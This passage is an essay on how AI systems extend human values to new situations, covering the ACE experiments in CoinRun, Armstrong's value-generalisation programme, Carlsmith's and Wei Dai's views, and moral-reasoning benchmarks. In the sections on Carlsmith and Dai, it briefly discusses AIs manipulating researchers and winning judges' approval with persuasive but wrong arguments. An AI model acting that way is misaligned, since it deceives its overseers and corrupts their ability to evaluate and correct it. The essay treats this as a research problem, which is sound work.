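In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the game in which agents learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. They moved the coin and let an agent explore 50 levels without telling it when it had succeeded. ACE compared the new images with those from training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For another agent, a person could choose the correct goal by looking at two images, each showing success under one of the goals. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

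| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with or without jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice between the goals | 71.70% |

Even the random agent does fairly well, because it often runs into the coin by accident. Ordinary training improved on its success rate by 3.6 percentage points, and ACE with one human choice improved on it by 16.2. ACE still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Trinh and colleagues had found that an ordinary agent's internal representation seemed to leave out the coin altogether. ACE worked from the game's images, which may be why it could find the coin.

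A simpler remedy is to vary the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that if the coin's position varies over just the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learns to fetch coins from anywhere. This is probably better when designers can foresee which features that occur together in training will later occur apart. ACE is more useful when they can't, but it needs examples of the new situation before it acts.

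Armstrong and colleagues tested one game with one change, and note that this is only a start. The game also had a correct answer from the beginning, because its designers wanted the agent to get the coin. In these experiments, the person choosing between rules never had to form a new judgment. A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts added that a person can compare two pictures but may not be able to compare two complicated abstract concepts inside an advanced AI.

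### Armstrong's 2026 programme

In 2026, Armstrong began looking for researchers and funding for a programme on value generalisation, preferably as a company. He distinguishes three ways a system might deal with new situations. In naive generalisation, it applies its existing categories unchanged, like a classifier that learned from photographs of wolves in snow and mistakes any pale background for a wolf. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it. In explicit generalisation, the system can extend concepts reliably by itself, and human oversight helps but is no longer essential.

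The programme has three stages. First, researchers would build systems that stop when they recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values. Next, they would teach systems to select the concepts that bear on the situation, so that the systems could ask people well-informed questions. In the last stage, systems would extend values with less and less human help.

Armstrong thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts against one another, but only once they have the right concepts. He points out that someone can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the central facts. There is some evidence that models are easily misled in this way. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant emotional images and stories to moral questions. This sometimes shifted models' judgments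 by 30 per cent or more, even when the right answer was clear. Background noise and the smell of cinnamon rolls can similarly affect people's moral judgments.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models identify the value behind a person's choices. In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments at length, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could infer that the patient wants explanations or that the patient wants family doctors. The researchers showed a model up to 40 choices in which a user always preferred one moral value combined with one superficial trait, such as harm avoidance with formal language over justice with informal language. They then swapped the traits and asked the model which option the user would choose.

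Nine models followed the value in only 30 per cent of their predictions, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. More examples didn't help, and larger models did slightly worse. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25 per cent, and telling them to go by the value raised it only to 33 per cent. Following the trait wasn't strictly a mistake, because the user's choices fitted both the value and the trait. But the models did well on a related task when the researchers told them which values were involved, so they seem to have trouble selecting the concept, as Armstrong would expect. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind the current frontier.

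### Will larger models learn it anyway?

Armstrong doubts that larger models and more data will supply the missing ability. He thinks current models recombine a vast amount of training data, and that as engineers patch each failure, new ones appear elsewhere. He says AI still feels on the verge of general intelligence, as it did in 2022.

The evidence is mixed. Larger models scored slightly lower in tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which fits Armstrong's view. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, and the best of them listed most of the considerations that people had judged relevant to a moral case. That is close to selecting the relevant concepts, the skill Armstrong thinks models lack. He could reply that the models read a written description of each case, so someone had already decided which facts to mention. He also says that engineers can usually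 get a model to pass a test once they make that test a target.

Some commenters also thought Armstrong underrated current models. One pointed out that people watching Diogenes would see a plucked chicken in detail, whereas Claude had only a few words to go on. Another thought language models generalise less well than people, but that the gap is smaller than many believe, and suggested household robots as a fairer test than most benchmarks. Armstrong's example was that fully autonomous cars don't exist, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, with remote staff to help when they get stuck. Armstrong concedes that both sides can treat the same evidence as strong confirmation of their views.

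His programme doesn't depend on the doubt about scaling. He considers the work more urgent if models learn to generalise by themselves, because an AI could work out what people would have wanted and still pursue something else. He wants value generalisation to be part of an AI's goals from the start.

Armstrong admits that this research would probably make AI more capable in general. To extend "happiness" beyond smiling, for example, a system has to learn how smiles, hormones and feelings are related, and that knowledge has many other uses. He doesn't expect general progress in AI to teach systems to extend values, because a scientific model can drop a concept that is no longer useful, as biology dropped vital force, but an AI meant to prevent suffering has to keep the concept of suffering. He would rather risk making AI more capable early, while systems are weaker. Someone who doubts that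 the programme will work has less reason to accept that risk.

### Being able to and being inclined to

Carlsmith also argues that advanced AIs need to be good at "human-like philosophy", by which he means extending concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. They also need the disposition to reason that way when it matters. He expects the capability to come eventually, since a superintelligent AI would be better than people at everything, including this. He worries more about the disposition, because an AI could know exactly how people would extend the concept of manipulation to a new case without being motivated to act accordingly.

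Language models already show signs of being able to extend human values well. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used an algorithm to find moral verdicts that cohered with one another, using models that had only been pretrained on text. Models finetuned on these verdicts did at least as well on standard tests as models finetuned on human labels. In a blind test reported in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophical texts by AI received higher average ratings than texts by human experts for clarity (4.6 against 3.9) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). But the moral tests compare models with judgments people have already made, and a clear, original essay can still extend a concept in a way its readers would reject.

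The disposition to extend human values well may be especially hard to instil because ethics lacks failed predictions to learn from. An AI trained in engineering or forecasting may pick up good reasoning habits without anyone aiming for them, but that training gives it no particular reason to extend ethical concepts as humans do.

He proposes starting with examples of skilled human reasoning, preferably from people who had to apply a principle to a new case in practice, since academic papers tend to argue about theory. Training in related skills, such as law, logic and literature, may also help. Because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, they could also grade an AI's reasoning, with help from other AIs once the reasoning became too difficult for people to judge alone. Armstrong agrees that records of moral reasoning would be useful, especially for his last stage,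 but he doubts they are enough, because people don't notice that a situation is strange by reasoning about it in words.

Carlsmith also wants experiments, which could involve letting AIs reflect on their principles at length, or even modify themselves in a contained setting, and observing where they end up. Tools for examining a model's internal activity might show how it reached a verdict. AI systems could help with all of this. Anthropic has reported that automated researchers found better remedies for ten known alignment failures than 28 experienced people did in up to eight hours each. But those failures came with benchmarks for measuring success, and there is no comparable benchmark for extending a concept well.

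Carlsmith would therefore start with AIs that reliably avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, then use them to work on the subtler problems. Decisions about space might wait for that work, but the problem of manipulation probably can't, because the AIs helping with the research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

### Who grades the philosopher?

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argues that these methods may not work. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and philosophy has no firm standard to check it against. Dai also considers human evaluations unsafe under superhuman optimization. An AI that searches hard enough for arguments that win a philosopher's approval may find ones that are persuasive but wrong. Dai thinks that using AIs to help human judges has produced underwhelming results so far, and that an AI might look philosophically competent while lacking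 important parts of human philosophy. Human traditions also disagree, so it is unclear whose reasoning an AI should learn.

Dai describes the risk that an AI will surpass people in most fields but remain poor at philosophy when it is too late to stop. Dai later noticed one narrow way to avoid this, in which the AIs recognise that they are bad at philosophy, understand the implications, and support a pause. Dai expects AIs to lack that insight by default as well, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to teach.

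These objections count most against training an AI to please human judges and less against experiments that only observe how it reasons. Carlsmith could also reply that early systems don't need to get philosophy right in general, as long as they avoid permanent mistakes. That reply is weakest for manipulation, where an AI that had learned to win its judges' approval could do the most harm.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that people seem to have some philosophical knowledge even though evolution didn't select for it, so it may come with general intelligence. If moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions, Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to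 find it more easily, because what people would care about is verifiable. But nobody can create those conditions in practice, and Freivogel's simulated reasoners often reached different conclusions from different starting points.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the AIs agree with the philosophers. The resulting AIs, by then somewhat better than their teachers, would grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that each generation can recognise work better than its own. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each round had an independent 5 per cent chance of rewarding some persuasive but bad habit of reasoning, there would be a 64 per cent chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

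The essay also includes a proposal from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might trust intuition more, for example, and others simplicity. Developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to those that did best. The tests would expose reasoning that is careless in general. But an AI with a strong preference for simplicity could do best in physics and then judge the contented servant by contentment alone, even though its success in physics would be no evidence that a good life depends on only one thing.

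### Why facts are not enough

Robert Miles and Alex Flint argue that a learner cannot avoid these problems in sufficiently strange situations by learning people's concepts from factual questions alone and leaving the values to people. According to *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, people revise their concepts when they meet a very new situation, and how they do so depends on what they value. Purely factual data leave those values out, so a learner could master all of people's current concepts and still be unable to predict how people would extend them.

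In a commenter's example from a related discussion, a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, so the dog seems healthy, but it will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. Moving the dog across the room is also a simple geometrical change, but it does no harm, and neither would mirroring a diamond. To know that mirroring is dangerous for a dog but trivial for a diamond, a learner has to know what people care about in each.

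Another participant replied that some extensions are safe under fairly weak assumptions, such as anything that follows logically from the training cases. That could help a system decide when to stop, but it wouldn't settle the case of the mirrored dog.

The argument applies to data that leave values out. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people value, which supplies part of what such data lack. That text contains fewer records of people revising a concept because a new situation required it. Franklin and colleagues point out that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts when novel situations arise, and that dictionaries keep updating their definitions. Court records include the reasoning as well as the result. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) collects 489 US Supreme Court cases, each with the court's opinion and a dissent, so a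 learner could learn how capable judges extended the same law differently. Most such cases, though, involve situations far less strange than a digital mind.

The choice of examples can matter as much as the number. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trained models on preferences in which an irrelevant feature usually predicted the winner, then added ties, pairs in which neither answer wins. On tests where the irrelevant feature did not predict the winner, accuracy was 71.0 per cent without ties and 80.2 per cent with 100 well-chosen ties. It took 300 unselected ties to reach the same accuracy.

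In the running example, a useful tie would be a judgment that the cheerful institution resident, at (4, 1), is no better off than familiar life A, at (1, 1). The two lives differ only in contentment, so this judgment rules out valuing a life by contentment alone or by the average of its two scores. People can make it from experience of real institutions, without having met a digital mind.

### Success without an answer key

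One commenter asked Armstrong how anyone could verify that an AI's moral goals were being met. He answered that with a good theory of generalisation, researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. This seems feasible for his first two stages, because researchers can hide a change in a situation and check whether a system notices it and asks about the right feature. For the last stage, they would have to say which of the ways humans extend their values count as good.

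Researchers could partly test whether a model extends values well by training it only on text from before 1950, asking it about a patient whose heart beats only because a machine breathes for them, and comparing its answer with what doctors and lawmakers later decided. Countries decided differently, so a fair test would check whether the model's answer included the main options and the reasons for them. Researchers also can't judge an extension by the opinions of the people who first stated the value. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote those words did not intend.

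Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for convergence, because different AIs should agree if they are finding the truth. But agreement among current models would be weak evidence, because models that learn from similar text can share a mistake. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time, although they usually followed the superficial trait rather than the value. Independent models that each followed the value 30 per cent of the time would have agreed in only about 58 per cent of cases. Convergence would be stronger evidence between systems with very different data and methods.

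A more modest test would judge the range of extensions a learner generates before it chooses one. Researchers could ask it to list the views people might adopt about the digital servant, with the reasons for each, and then have several groups debate the question under different conditions. If the groups settled on a view missing from the list, the learner would have failed, even if nobody could show that the view was correct.
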